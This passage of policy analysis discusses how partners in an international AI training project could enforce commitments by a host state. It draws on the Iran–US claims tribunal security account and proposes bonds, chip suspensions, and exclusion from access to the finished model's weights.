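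Iran pointed out that every award against it had been paid from the account in full and immediately, and this remained true after it stopped adding money. Its promise to add more was much less reliable. A host should therefore deposit its whole bond at the start. If it loses the bond, the partners should not have to rely on its promise to replace it. They could suspend its right to order another halt, or stop sending it new chips, until it replaces the bond.

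It would be harder to get a host to post a bond than it was to get a guarantee from Iran, because the United States already held Iran's assets when the two governments negotiated. Iran complained that nobody had ever required a state to give such a guarantee in international litigation, and that the United States had given no similar security. A host would also have a good argument for demanding bonds from its partners, since they could withhold chips or staff after it had built a power station for them.

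The partners could also threaten to deny the host access to the finished model. They could do this without entering its territory, and near the end of a run, access might be worth far more to the host than any bond. In Forethought's proposal, six founders could decrypt the weights without the host's part of the key and decide how to share the model among themselves.

Unlike a monetary penalty, this one would fall more heavily on a host that is bluffing about the danger than on a sincere one, even if the panel were not very accurate. A host that sincerely believes the model is dangerous loses little if it cannot use it, at least until the partners have fixed the problem, whereas a bluffing host loses something it wants.

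Exclusion would not deter a host that had already copied the weights or preferred its own national model. The partners might also be tempted to find a host guilty so that they could divide its share, which is the problem Williamson saw with valuable hostages. The panel should therefore decide whether to exclude a host, and an excluded host should be able to regain access if later tests prove it right.
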